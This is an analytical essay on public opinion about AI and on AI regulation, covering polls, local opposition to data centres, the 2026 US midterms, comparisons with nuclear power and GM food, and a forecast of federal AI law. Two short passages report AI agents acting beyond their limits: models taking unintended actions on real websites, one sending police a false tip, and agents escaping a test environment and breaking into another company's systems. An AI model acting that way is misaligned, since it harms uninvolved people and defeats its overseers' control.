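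People who expected benefits from AI were more willing to see it used, but this expectation did not drive their views on governing it. Values such as individualism, equality, caution about risk and distrust of technology helped predict attitudes to AI in general. The data can't confirm the model's assumption that expected benefits shape support for use and not the reverse, since people who already like a technology may overstate its benefits.

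The researchers also surveyed 425 graduate students taking an AI course, most of whom worked in technology. The students were much keener than the public on using AI, scoring 1.17 points higher on a five-point scale, but their support for government regulation was almost the same.

Heavy users of AI also want it regulated, as we would expect if liking AI and wanting rules for it are largely separate. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports on a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 Americans taken that October. Of all respondents, 76% said the government was doing too little to regulate AI.

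| How often people use AI | Government does too little to regulate AI and data centres |
|---|---|
| Daily | 73% |
| Weekly | 77% |
| Monthly | 78% |
| Less often | 84% |
| Never | 76% |

In Navigator's poll, 40% of frequent AI users were hopeful and 26% were anxious, but 62% wanted more regulation, as did 57% of people who said they loved the technology. Uber's and TikTok's customers defended them against regulators in some disputes, but AI companies can't count on the same support from their users. However, none of these questions was about losing a chatbot or paying more for it, and TikTok's users objected mainly when they might lose the app.

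In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg asked 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States to choose between imaginary AI regulations shown in pairs (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Each regulation favoured either safety or innovation, put either governments or companies in charge, and applied either nationally or internationally. The researchers varied these features at random to estimate how much each affected people's choices.

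People chose a regulation that favoured safety about 56% of the time and one that favoured innovation about 44% of the time, a gap roughly four times as large as for the other two features. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, weaker in India, and too small in China to rule out chance. People in the United States and China lacked the preference for international rules that people in the other five countries had, perhaps because their countries lead in AI and have more to lose from sharing control.

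Lundgren and Tallberg found across seven countries that people who saw AI as risky, and those who said they knew more about it, were more likely to agree that it "requires regulation". Whether someone was on the left or the right made no difference. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) seems to contradict this. It analysed a June 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany and found that support for legal requirements depended strongly on political alignment and on whether people thought existing rules were adequate. Both results may be right. Lundgren and Tallberg estimated a single effect of ideology for all seven countries, so if the right is warier of AI in one country and the left in another, the differences would partly cancel out.

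Attitudes to science may matter more than politics to people's views on AI. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) used provisional data from the World Values Survey, which had asked 40,960 people in 24 countries whether AI was good or bad for humanity. Optimism about science and technology was the best predictor of a favourable answer overall and one of the best in every country. Flanders and Nungsari also sorted people into eleven groups by their values, without looking at their views on AI. The favourable share ranged only from 49% to 62%, so every group was divided, and people's other values did not yet reliably predict their opinion of AI.

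### ChatGPT, jobs and the incidents of 2026

The timing of the jump in Pew's surveys suggests that ChatGPT contributed to it, though concern did not rise immediately after the launch. OpenAI released the chatbot on 30 November 2022, and Pew's next survey, that December, found concern at 38%, almost the same as a year earlier. By August 2023 it was 52%. In those eight months, tens of millions of people tried a chatbot, OpenAI released a much stronger model, and hundreds of AI researchers signed a statement that compared the danger of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Pew's surveys are too far apart to separate the effect of the product from that of the warnings.

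Concern rose by 13 to 16 points in all four of Pew's age groups, which suggests a cause that reached everybody at once, such as the news. The rise was smaller in Britain, though the survey question was different. Dreksler and colleagues report that the share of people there who thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits rose by 5 points between July 2022 and August 2023.

After Three Mile Island, support for nuclear power partly recovered once the accident was no longer in the news. Concern about AI has not fallen back in Pew's surveys. One difference is that AI stayed in the news, so people kept seeing reminders of whatever had worried them in 2023.

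Fear of job losses is the most likely cause of the more recent change among young people. The share of Americans who told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Gallup asked about the next ten years and found a rise from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026. Pew's figures by age allow a rough test of whether these fears and general concern about AI rise together.

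| Age | Expect fewer jobs, 2024 | Expect fewer jobs, 2026 | More concerned than excited, 2024 | More concerned than excited, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61% | 73% | 39% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 66% | 74% | 47% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 69% | 72% | 56% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 58% | 63% | 59% | 59% |

Across all four groups, the more fear of job losses grew, the more general concern grew. With so few groups, this could be luck, and people who turned against AI for another reason may also have become more pessimistic about jobs. Something other than job prospects must have reassured people aged 50 to 64, whose general concern fell by 9 points while they became slightly more pessimistic about work. Pollsters also disagree about young people. In May 2026, CBS News (2026) still found them somewhat less likely than older people to expect job losses.

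These fears probably spread more through news and conversation than through personal experience. In both April 2025 and March 2026, 21% of Americans said AI affected their day-to-day lives a lot, while the share who said it didn't affect them at all rose from 14% to 17%, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). Yet 55% in March 2026 expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Worry about one's own job started lower but has also grown. Dreksler and colleagues report that 31% of American adults were fairly or very worried in early 2025 that their type of work would be automated, up from 23% in 2021.

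Two incidents in 2026 might have shocked the public as reactor accidents once did. In the American and Israeli war on Iran, which began in February, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek article from November, reports that officials blamed outdated intelligence, too much reliance on AI and ignored warnings. Palantir, whose AI-enabled targeting system the American military used, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. On 9 October, the AI company Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites. One had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders.

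The polls show no clear effect from either incident. Pew's measure of concern rose by 2 points between its 2025 survey and June 2026, four months into the war, which could be chance. Gallup's rose by 8 points, but over a year in which much else happened. Anthropic's disclosure came after the AP-NORC and Navigator polls, so it can't have caused the worry they recorded. None of these series has surveys from both just before and just after either incident, as the Harris polls did for Three Mile Island, so they could have missed a brief reaction.

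### Data centres as a local dispute

An American company can usually release an AI model without asking anyone's permission, but the data centres that run the models need land, water, a lot of electricity and, in most places, local consent. People who dislike what is happening with AI can do little about the software, but they can object to a data centre at a town meeting.

In March 2026 Gallup first asked Americans whether they favoured or opposed an AI data centre in their area, using the same wording as its question about nuclear plants. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71% were opposed, 48% strongly, compared with 53% opposed to a nuclear plant. HotHardware reports that opposition to data centres had risen from about 47% in late 2025, but the earlier figure must come from another pollster, so nobody can tell how much of the increase is real.

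Most opponents objected to data centres for reasons other than AI itself. In a follow-up survey in April, half of them mentioned the resources that data centres use, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. About one in five mentioned traffic, crowding or the loss of land, and a similar share mentioned higher bills or other costs. Most of the few remaining answers were worries about AI. Supporters mostly hoped for jobs.

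Opposition to local data centres barely differed by age, education or income, whereas general concern about AI varies considerably with age in some years. The largest divide Gallup reports is between people who worried about the quality of the environment, 78% of whom opposed a local data centre, and those who didn't, of whom 52% were opposed.

Local governments acted quickly to restrict data centres. HotHardware reports that dozens had already imposed moratoria, and more followed on 3 November 2026, when voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres. Only one town voted in favour of data centres, according to the CNBC and Bloomberg reports quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributes the results to anger over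 utility bills and pollution and notes that Black environmental organisers had waged this fight for years. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, adds the wish for local control as a reason.

Measures reach the ballot where opponents have already organised, so these towns aren't typical. But with 71% opposed nationally, many other towns would probably have voted the same way.

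Nuclear plants sometimes gained local support as construction approached, as in Matagorda County, Texas, in the 1970s. Data centres offer towns less, since they employ few people once they are running, and residents may suspect that their own bills will cover the cost of the extra power. Towns also have more control over data centres than they had over reactors, because no federal agency licenses data centres and land use is mostly a local matter. But if one county refuses a project, the developer may build it in the next, so local opposition may not reduce the total number of data centres.

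### Salience and party in the 2026 midterms

In December 2025 only 7% of Americans put AI among the five issues they most wanted the president and Congress to work on. Navigator found 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in early October, the largest increase for any issue it tested that year. AI was then level with crime and taxes but far behind inflation, at 61%. The priority people gave AI changed more over those ten months than their support for more regulation, which rose by only six points.

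Republicans had been more worried about AI than Democrats from 2021, but by June 2025 the gap had closed, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats more concerned than excited, according to *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI*, a Pew analysis reposted in May 2026. On several poll questions in 2026, Democrats were warier than Republicans.

| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
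|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly oppose a local data centre | 56% | 39% | Gallup |
| AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% | Labow |
| More anxious than hopeful about AI | 46% | 34% | Navigator Research |
| Want more regulation of AI | 74% | 61% | Navigator Research |
| Government does too little to regulate AI | 86% | 68% | Agsten and Bruine de Bruin |

These questions differ from Pew's, so the results don't prove that the same people changed their minds. But the pattern is what we would expect if people were taking cues from party leaders. President Trump promoted AI and opposed state rules for it, which gave Democrats a reason to distrust the technology and Republicans a reason to defend it. In 2018, when Trump was also president but had not yet emphasized AI, Zhang and Dafoe found that Democrats supported developing it more than Republicans did.

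Democrats and Republicans remained only slightly divided on AI. Majorities of both parties wanted more regulation, and AP-NORC found that similar shares of each wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control and protecting American workers. In the same poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Rasmussen reported a significant Democratic advantage the same month, perhaps because it questioned voters rather than all adults or gave people who distrust both parties less opportunity to say so.

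Candidates had some reason to think a tough position on AI would help them. In September, 71% of respondents preferred candidates who supported stricter limits on AI, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026). Respondents didn't have to weigh AI against prices or health care, as voters do in an election.

The AI industry tried to influence the 2026 midterms through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that these super PACs changed tactics after a backlash in both parties. AI and cryptocurrency companies together spent $250 million. In the twelve competitive races with a result by the next morning, their side lost nine, and $74.7 million of their money went to losers, compared with $28.3 million to winners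 (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*). *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans the AI super PACs backed lost. Public First, which had campaigned on the other side, called the results a crushing blow to the industry's efforts against regulation.

The results are weaker evidence of a revolt against AI than that suggests. Democrats led by 12 points in Quinnipiac's national poll in September and then won control of Congress. Many Republicans in close races would have lost regardless of who paid for their advertisements. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) points out that the industry's candidates won every time in safe seats, but those wins prove just as little. Still, the industry's spending evidently couldn't overcome a bad year for Republicans, which matters to politicians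 who had feared that spending.

Anger about data centres probably won Democrats some votes. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits it with helping them in important races. In Texas, the new senator, James Talarico, wanted to end a sales tax exemption for data centres that may cost the state $3.3 billion, and the new governor, Gina Hinojosa, had called for a moratorium until legislators could pass restrictions. A local organiser quoted in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) said rural voters noticed that politicians who were closing their schools for lack of money were giving billions to data centres. These voters were complaining about public spending, and might have made the same complaint about any industry that received such a subsidy.

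### What opinion contributed to AI law

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT's release, and the EU adopted it in 2024. The act bans a few uses of AI, such as scoring citizens by their behaviour, and sets requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as choosing whom to hire. Before adopting it, lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models like those behind chatbots.

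Public opinion made this law politically possible more than it created pressure for it. Nearly nine in ten Europeans agreed in 2017 that AI needs careful management, but officials chose the approach and worked out the categories. Cremaschi and colleagues found that the Germans who learned of the law were mostly those who were already interested in AI and looked for information about it.

The Commission's later proposal to loosen the law had even less to do with public demand. In November 2025 it proposed postponing the rules for high-risk AI, due to take effect in August 2026, until as late as December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into products. It argued that technical standards weren't ready and that European companies needed simpler rules. A month later, in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, Germans were among those who most clearly preferred safety to innovation. Producers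 and governments had also led the loosening of Europe's rules on gene-edited plants, but in that case people liked the idea of the plants when pollsters described them.

In the United States, states acted before Congress. Colorado passed a broad law in 2024 on AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, then postponed its start date. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. A year later he signed a milder law that requires those developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York adopted a similar law in December 2025.

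National concern about AI was almost the same when Newsom vetoed the first bill as when he signed the second, at 51% and 50% in Pew's surveys. A change in public opinion therefore doesn't explain the different outcomes. The second bill required less of companies, and some of them accepted it. Because so few voters considered AI a priority, legislators could also settle the details with experts and lobbyists, much as Culpepper describes for corporate takeovers.

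In Washington, the companies mainly wanted to replace such laws with a single, lighter national standard, or at least to block them. This is called federal pre-emption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI rules for ten years. The Senate removed that part in July by 99 votes to 1, after state officials from both parties and child-safety campaigners objected. In December President Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, since a president can't repeal them himself.

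Most Americans wanted more regulation, so pre-emption without strong national rules went against majority opinion. But the Senate vote came well before AI was a priority for many voters, and organised opponents probably mattered more than public pressure. Polls don't settle which level of government people would choose. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin found that 59% didn't trust the national government at all to do what is best for society on data centres, and 71% said the same of big technology companies. When Navigator let people name up to three bodies they would trust to regulate AI, 48% chose independent experts, 33% a new federal agency and 21% AI companies.

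As of December 2026, the most drastic proposal in Congress was the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced that September and which had not become law. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, a critical article in the magazine Reason, the act would outlaw AI far more capable than people, outlaw systems that show warning signs listed in the bill, and pause advanced AI development.

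Supporters of a ban can point to the 64% who think AI is moving too fast and to the eight in ten who told AP-NORC that the government should make it a priority to keep AI under human control, but neither question mentioned a ban. In Eom and colleagues' survey, only 26.5% agreed that creating AI is wrong whatever its benefits, and 49.5% disagreed, though respondents were judging AI in general. In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe asked about machines that could do almost every economically relevant task better than the typical person. More people expected such machines to harm humanity than to benefit it (34% to 26%), yet slightly more supported developing them than opposed it (31% to 27%). People who expect harm from a technology don't always want to forbid it, and on this evidence strict supervision of AI has much firmer public support than a ban.

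## Forecasting opinion and regulation of AI from this record

A forecaster could try to predict four things about AI: how many people will support it or want rules for it, how much they will care, whether a law will pass, and what form it will take. Earlier technologies are the best guide to the form of the law.

When people both wanted and feared a technology, lawmakers usually attached conditions to it instead of banning it, and they tended to spare whatever was already in use. Sweden and Switzerland kept their running reactors and ruled out new ones. Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research stopped no work under way in 1990. AI law has started similarly. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared American state bills up to June 2026 and found that the strictest ones failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did became law. Germany's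 nuclear phase-out and Australia's social media ban were harsher, but large majorities had wanted them beforehand.

Polls about AI are a better guide to the level of support than older technologies are, at least for a year or two, since Pew's main measure of concern has barely moved since 2023. The older cases are mostly a warning against extrapolating further, because the share of Americans who would accept a local nuclear reactor halved between 1971 and 1980. Salience is harder to predict, and for AI it roughly doubled in the two months before the 2026 midterms. Whether a law passes depends heavily on who holds office and whose consent the law needs, so similar public opinion has led to opposite results.

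### Nine cases compared

The entries below are judgements, and a historian could dispute several of them.

| Case | Early opinion | Trigger | Organised opponents | Benefit to users | Partisan division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data banks, US | Keen and uneasy | Data center plan, 1965 | A few legislators | Indirect | Slight |
| Reactors, US | 57% would accept one nearby | Experts' dispute, about 1970; Three Mile Island, 1979 | Strong | Same as other power | Slight |
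| Reactors, Germany | 62% wanted a phase-out | Fukushima, 2011 | Strong | Same as other power | Strong |
| GM food, EU | Supporters led | Unlabelled soya, 1996 | Strong | None obvious | Slight |
| GM food, US | Mildly worried | None that lasted | Weak | None obvious | Slight |
| Embryo research, Britain | Depended on its purpose | First IVF birth, 1978 | Strong in Parliament | Obvious for IVF | Cut across parties |
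| Stem cells, US | Mostly no firm view | Cells isolated, 1998 | Strong | Hoped-for cures | Grew from 2004 |
| Nanotechnology | Vaguely hopeful | None that lasted | Weak | Rarely noticed | Slight |
| Social media, Australia | 61% wanted a ban for under-16s | Leaked research, 2021 | Bereaved parents | Obvious | Slight |

| Case | Route to restriction | Delay after trigger | Later reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
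| Data banks, US | Plan shelved, then Privacy Act | 3 and 9 years | None |
| Reactors, US | Courts, states, agency rules | About a year each time | Government promotes reactors again |
| Reactors, Germany | Statute | Under 4 months | Opinion turned, law stayed |
| GM food, EU | Shops, then blocked approvals | About 2 years | Partial, 2004 and 2026 |
| GM food, US | Vermont's labelling law | No trigger | Federal law overrode it, 2016 |
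| Embryo research, Britain | Licensing statute | 12 years | Permitted uses widened, 2001 |
| Stem cells, US | President's funding limit | 3 years | Lifted, 2009 |
| Nanotechnology | Existing rules | No trigger | None |
| Social media, Australia | Statute | 3 years | None by December 2026 |

### Simple rules and the cases that break them

Accidents tend to speed up restrictions that organised groups already want. Before Fukushima, Germany's opponents of nuclear power already had a movement, a party and an earlier phase-out law to return to. This rule fits the record better than what is probably the most popular one, that an accident brings lasting restriction. Germany's response to Fukushima and the American reactor rules that followed Three Mile Island fit the popular rule, but Britain changed almost nothing after Fukushima, and Europe restricted GM food without any accident.

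AI had something like a series of accidents in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents, according to LawAI (2026). In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that California's governor signed two bills, one providing for independent organisations to assess new frontier models and the other for a register of AI auditors. Neither requires the "kill switch" in the bill he vetoed in 2024. Congress had passed no comparable law by early December, but most of the delays in the table are much longer than five months.

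Whether users can feel a technology's benefit is also an unreliable predictor of whether it will be restricted. IVF fits the expected pattern, and so does GM food in Europe, which offered shoppers no obvious benefit and met strong opposition. But American shoppers gained just as little from GM food, and it stayed on sale. Australian teenagers used social media every day and still lost their right to an account, though they are a weaker counterexample because they couldn't vote.

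Nor does a majority reliably get its way, as Germans found in 2010 over reactors and Americans found for years over GM labels.

The rule that best fits this record is that a technology gets restricted where organised opponents can reach an institution with the power to block it. Opponents found that power in American courts, European governments and President Bush's control of research funding. British embryo research is a partial exception, because its opponents won a Commons vote in 1985 but eventually lost. The rule is also easier to apply in hindsight than in advance. In 1970, few people would have predicted that the Atomic Energy Commission would start to lose control in a federal appeals court.

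Nine cases can't establish any of these rules. Even if we simplify the five features in the first table to yes or no, there are 32 possible combinations, and nine cases can cover at most nine of them. The cases also aren't a random sample, because researchers write most about technologies that caused trouble. Even if they were, and we count five of the nine as lasting restrictions, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of lasting restriction would run from 21% to 86%.

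The nine cases also aren't independent, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests. Greenpeace campaigned against both nuclear reactors and GM crops. Scientists and officials approached nanotechnology with the GM dispute in mind, which may be one reason it caused little controversy.

### The nuclear and GM analogies

Most comparisons of AI with nuclear technology are about weapons, treaties and safety rules, and include little about public opinion. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison object that AI has uses throughout the economy, that it is digital and hard to detect, that private companies lead its development, and that people disagree about its risks.

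Hatz replies that a comparison can help even when the two things differ, because we can learn from finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. That is a good defence of using the analogy to generate ideas, but a forecaster can take a probability from it only if the two technologies are alike in whatever caused the outcome.

*Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses nuclear power to argue that bans or crushing rules could stop progress in AI while the rest of society moves on. It says someone in 1978 would have been surprised to hear that the United States would build no new nuclear plants until 2023. Utilities did finish many plants that were already under way. A larger problem with the comparison is that reactor orders stopped mainly for economic reasons, whereas demand for AI is growing, so rules would have to play a much larger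 part in stopping AI.

The fullest case for the GM analogy is Harrison's *Go Mobilize?* (2023), which rests on 70 to 80 hours of reading about GM crops and a survey of six historians. Harrison thinks GM crops resemble AI because powerful companies expected large profits from them and no disaster had shown what they could do. Small protests got a lot of press coverage, and European campaigners beat a well-funded industry. He still thought a pause in AI development was unlikely in the short run, mainly because protesters had few political allies. (He discloses that he has joined AI protests himself.)

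Two of his premises have since changed, in opposite directions. He judged that AI companies were probably not lobbying much harder than the biotechnology industry once had, which spent $140 million on lobbying in the United States between 1998 and 2003. AI and cryptocurrency companies spent $250 million on the 2026 midterms alone, though campaign spending isn't quite the same as lobbying. But AI's critics also have allies now. In a letter after the elections, Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, urged his party's next Senate leader to have a plan for regulating AI on day one and to have the Senate consider banning AI systems that improve themselves (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026).

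In the companion essay *Efficacy of AI Activism*, Harrison (2023) estimated how much protest had raised the chance of various restrictions. His ranges are 30 to 50 percentage points for Europe's GM moratorium, 10 to 30 for the German phase-out and 5 to 25 for the first national bans on CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer. He spent only a few hours on each case and looked for cases where protest might have mattered, so the figures can't be used to estimate how often protest works.

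Harrison's argument about which technologies to compare AI with is stronger. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, had argued that general-purpose technologies such as electricity always spread in the end. Harrison answers that individual inventors developed many of those technologies, whereas a handful of very large companies build the most capable AI. A government can find and regulate a few companies much more easily than scattered inventors.

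Activists disagree about how far to copy earlier movements. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that some want broad public campaigns like those on climate change, while the AI safety movement has mostly worked out of public view.

### Where AI differs

Far more people knowingly use AI than ever chose a GM food. In Verasight's *2026 Predictions Report* (2026), 60% of Americans had used a chatbot in the past month, and 56% felt at least some anxiety about AI. Politicians who threaten a familiar product tend to regret it, as TikTok's opponents did, but few of the proposed AI laws would take away people's chatbots. Harrison points out that limits on training future models would leave today's in place, so wide use may protect existing models from regulation much better than unreleased ones.

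AI also has many separate applications, which makes it hard to boycott, as was true of nanotechnology. Legislators can restrict one use without touching the rest, so narrow laws are easier to pass and a general law is harder. Unlike nanotechnology, however, AI relies on data centres, which give critics a large, visible target.

AI changes so quickly that laws about it are hard to write. Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research has lasted partly because human embryos develop at the same pace every year. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, offers a comparison from computer security. Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting serious incidents, but four years later there was still no settled definition of the incidents companies must report. An AI law might also pass and then bind nobody for years. Yet fast change could also keep AI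 in the news by causing one incident after another, whereas major reactor accidents came years apart.

Pew Research Center (2025) found that 56% of American adults were extremely or very concerned about AI eliminating jobs, compared with 25% of the AI experts it surveyed. Such fears could make AI a bigger political issue than nuclear reactors or genetically modified soya, which never threatened most office workers' jobs. They might also lead to very different laws. The automation commission of the 1960s recommended public jobs and a minimum income rather than restrictions on automation.

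Harrison's essay on the legal site Verfassungsblog argues that it may be too pessimistic to expect great-power rivalry to stop governments from holding AI back. Rivalry is the usual reason for doubting that any government will do so, because a country that slows down is thought to yield the field to less careful rivals. Harrison's examples of restraint include Sweden, which abandoned a nuclear weapons programme in 1968. Rivalry can even cause restrictions. In June 2026 the American government used export controls to suspend foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

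Some of the people building AI say it is dangerous. In an online discussion of his essay, Harrison, posting as charlieh943, suggested that the atomic scientists who founded a journal to warn about the bomb might be a closer parallel than GM protesters. The biologists who warned about recombinant DNA in 1974 seem closer still. Their warnings made the danger credible, but their willingness to restrain themselves helped make a national law look unnecessary, and Congress never passed one. Forecasters disagree about whether restraint will have the same effect with AI. When Anthropic held back its Mythos model, some in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey took it as a sign that governments would soon have to act, while others thought voluntary restraint would replace government action.

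### Published forecasts

People who follow AI closely have tended to overestimate how much everyone else cares about it. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025) describes a survey in which 421 people, responding between November 2024 and January 2025, made predictions about AI for the next year. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that they were about right on AI's test scores, underestimated revenue growth and overestimated AI's salience to the public.

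The usual measure of salience is Gallup's monthly question about the country's most important problem. In December 2025, only about 1% of Americans named computers or technology, close to the 1.15% in *What percentage of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement*, a page on Metaculus, a site that pools many people's forecasts. Metaculus users expect a much larger share in January 2028. One reading of *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* (2025) was 19.3%, and another Metaculus reading was 11.7%. Commenters who expected a lower figure pointed out that even immigration was at only 14%.

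Around December 2025, users of the play-money site Manifold gave AI a 50% chance of being a top-three issue for American voters in 2028. On the same page, *Will American opinion of AI improve in 2026, according to Gallup?*, they gave a 33% chance that at least 13% of Americans would say AI does more good than harm. Gallup's 2026 results imply that at most about 9% said so.

Forecasts about legislation vary a lot in quality. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation* and Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025) report combined crowd estimates. *US enacts AI safety bill before 2027* gives betting market odds, and *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* comes from a Manifold market with hardly any traders. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a standing panel of AI experts.

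| Event | Date of forecast | Chance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal law regulating AI before 2026 | End of 2025 | 1% | RAND Forecasting Initiative |
| Federal law, regulation or order mandating safety checks before 20 January 2029 | August 2025 | 35% | Metaculus |
| AI safety law or executive order in 2026 | January 2026 | 37% | Manifold market |
| Federal AI safety law before 2027 | About May 2026 | 27.5% | Betting market |
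| US, UK or EU restricts an AI model's first release on safety grounds | May–June 2026 | 25% by 2028, 50% by 2030, 75% by 2034 | Forecasting Research Institute |

RAND's crowd correctly predicted that no law would pass in 2025. The betting market gave a 27.5% chance of a law by the end of 2026. That now looks too high, since only a few weeks remain and no law has passed, but one outcome is weak evidence against a probability forecast.

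### Will Congress bind AI developers by the end of 2028?

Suppose a forecaster in early December 2026 wants to estimate the chance that the United States will enact, by 31 December 2028, a statute binding developers of the most capable AI models. RAND's definition is a good starting point. Congress must pass a bill, and the president must sign it or have his veto overridden. The bill must create binding requirements that explicitly mention AI. Executive orders, research funding and study committees don't count. For this forecast, the requirements must also concern safety and apply to developers of the most capable models.

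Congress passed no such law in the four years after ChatGPT appeared. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, included only one enacted law by mid-June, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers publishing intimate images without consent. Laplace's rule of succession gives a simple estimate of the chance of something that hasn't happened yet by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After two Congresses without a law, the estimate for the next one is 1/(2 + 2), or 25%. In Gilens and Page's data, policy changes with 80% support happened within four years 43% of the time, which also works out to about 25% in two years if the chance is the same every year.

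That 25% base rate can be split by whether a major incident occurs, meaning one that kills people or shuts down an essential service, that officials blame mainly on an AI model, and that leads the national news for weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, and a one in four chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2031. Together these imply about a 16% chance by 2031, or roughly 7% by the end of 2028 if the risk is spread evenly. A much smaller event could shock the public, so a 30% chance of a major incident by the end of 2028 seems reasonable, though it is a guess. If an incident makes a law two and a half times as likely, the chance of a law is 17% without one and 43% with one. That multiplier is also a guess, because nine past cases are too few to estimate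 it.

These figures do not account for who is in power. In *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*, Giella (2026) reports that a candidate to lead the new Democratic majority in the Senate wants mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for developers. According to Hickenlooper's letter, the party could hold as many as 56 Senate seats. It would still need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster, and at least eleven to override a veto.

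President Trump is the other obstacle. His June 2026 executive order rejects mandatory licensing and asks developers to give the government voluntary access to new models up to 30 days before release, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*. But he also wants to override state AI laws and might accept some binding rules in exchange.

Two drafts from 2026 offer that kind of bargain. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft by a Republican and a Democrat that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years and require leading developers to be audited twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected it within hours. They will soon control the chamber. Stan's *Senate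 AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a Senate draft that would override state laws but give companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models.

| | No major incident | Major incident |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this situation | 70% | 30% |
| Chance of a law from the base rate alone | 17% | 43% |
| Congress passes a qualifying bill | 50% | 80% |
| The bill then becomes law | 40% | 65% |
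| Revised chance of a law | 20% | 52% |

Weighting the last row by the first gives about 30% (0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 52%). The new Congress raises the estimate only slightly above the base rate because the president can still refuse. Metaculus' forecast of 35% is close, but it also covered regulations and executive orders and was made before the midterms.

The total depends most on the president's willingness to sign a bill, and almost as much on whether Congress passes one. We can see this by moving each assumption up or down by 20 percentage points in both columns, one at a time. Changing the chance of an incident gives totals between 23% and 36%. The range is 20% to 39% for the chance that Congress passes a bill, and 18% to 41% for the chance that the bill then becomes law.

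The definition of "binding" may matter even more. The Institute for Security and Technology discusses a framework in which a federal office must evaluate each frontier model before release but can't block it, and developers may go ahead if the office misses its deadline. A law like that would count as binding here. If only laws that let officials stop a release counted, a forecast of 10% would be easier to defend than 30%.

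### What should change the estimate

A clear statement from Trump would be the most informative news. If he promised to sign a qualifying bill, and that raised its chance of becoming law once passed to 90%, the total probability would reach about 53%. If he threatened to veto any such bill, that chance might fall to 5% without an incident and 25% with one, and the total would drop to 8%.

In Congress, the number of Republican senators who sponsor a binding bill is the indicator to watch. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, reported in September that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate but might not do so quickly. If no committee has approved a bill by the end of 2027, the estimate should probably be halved to 15%, because 2028 is an election year and leaves little time to pass one.

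A major incident would raise the estimate to about 52%, but only after officials blamed an AI model for it. Nine months after the strike on the school in Minab, people were still arguing about the software's role.

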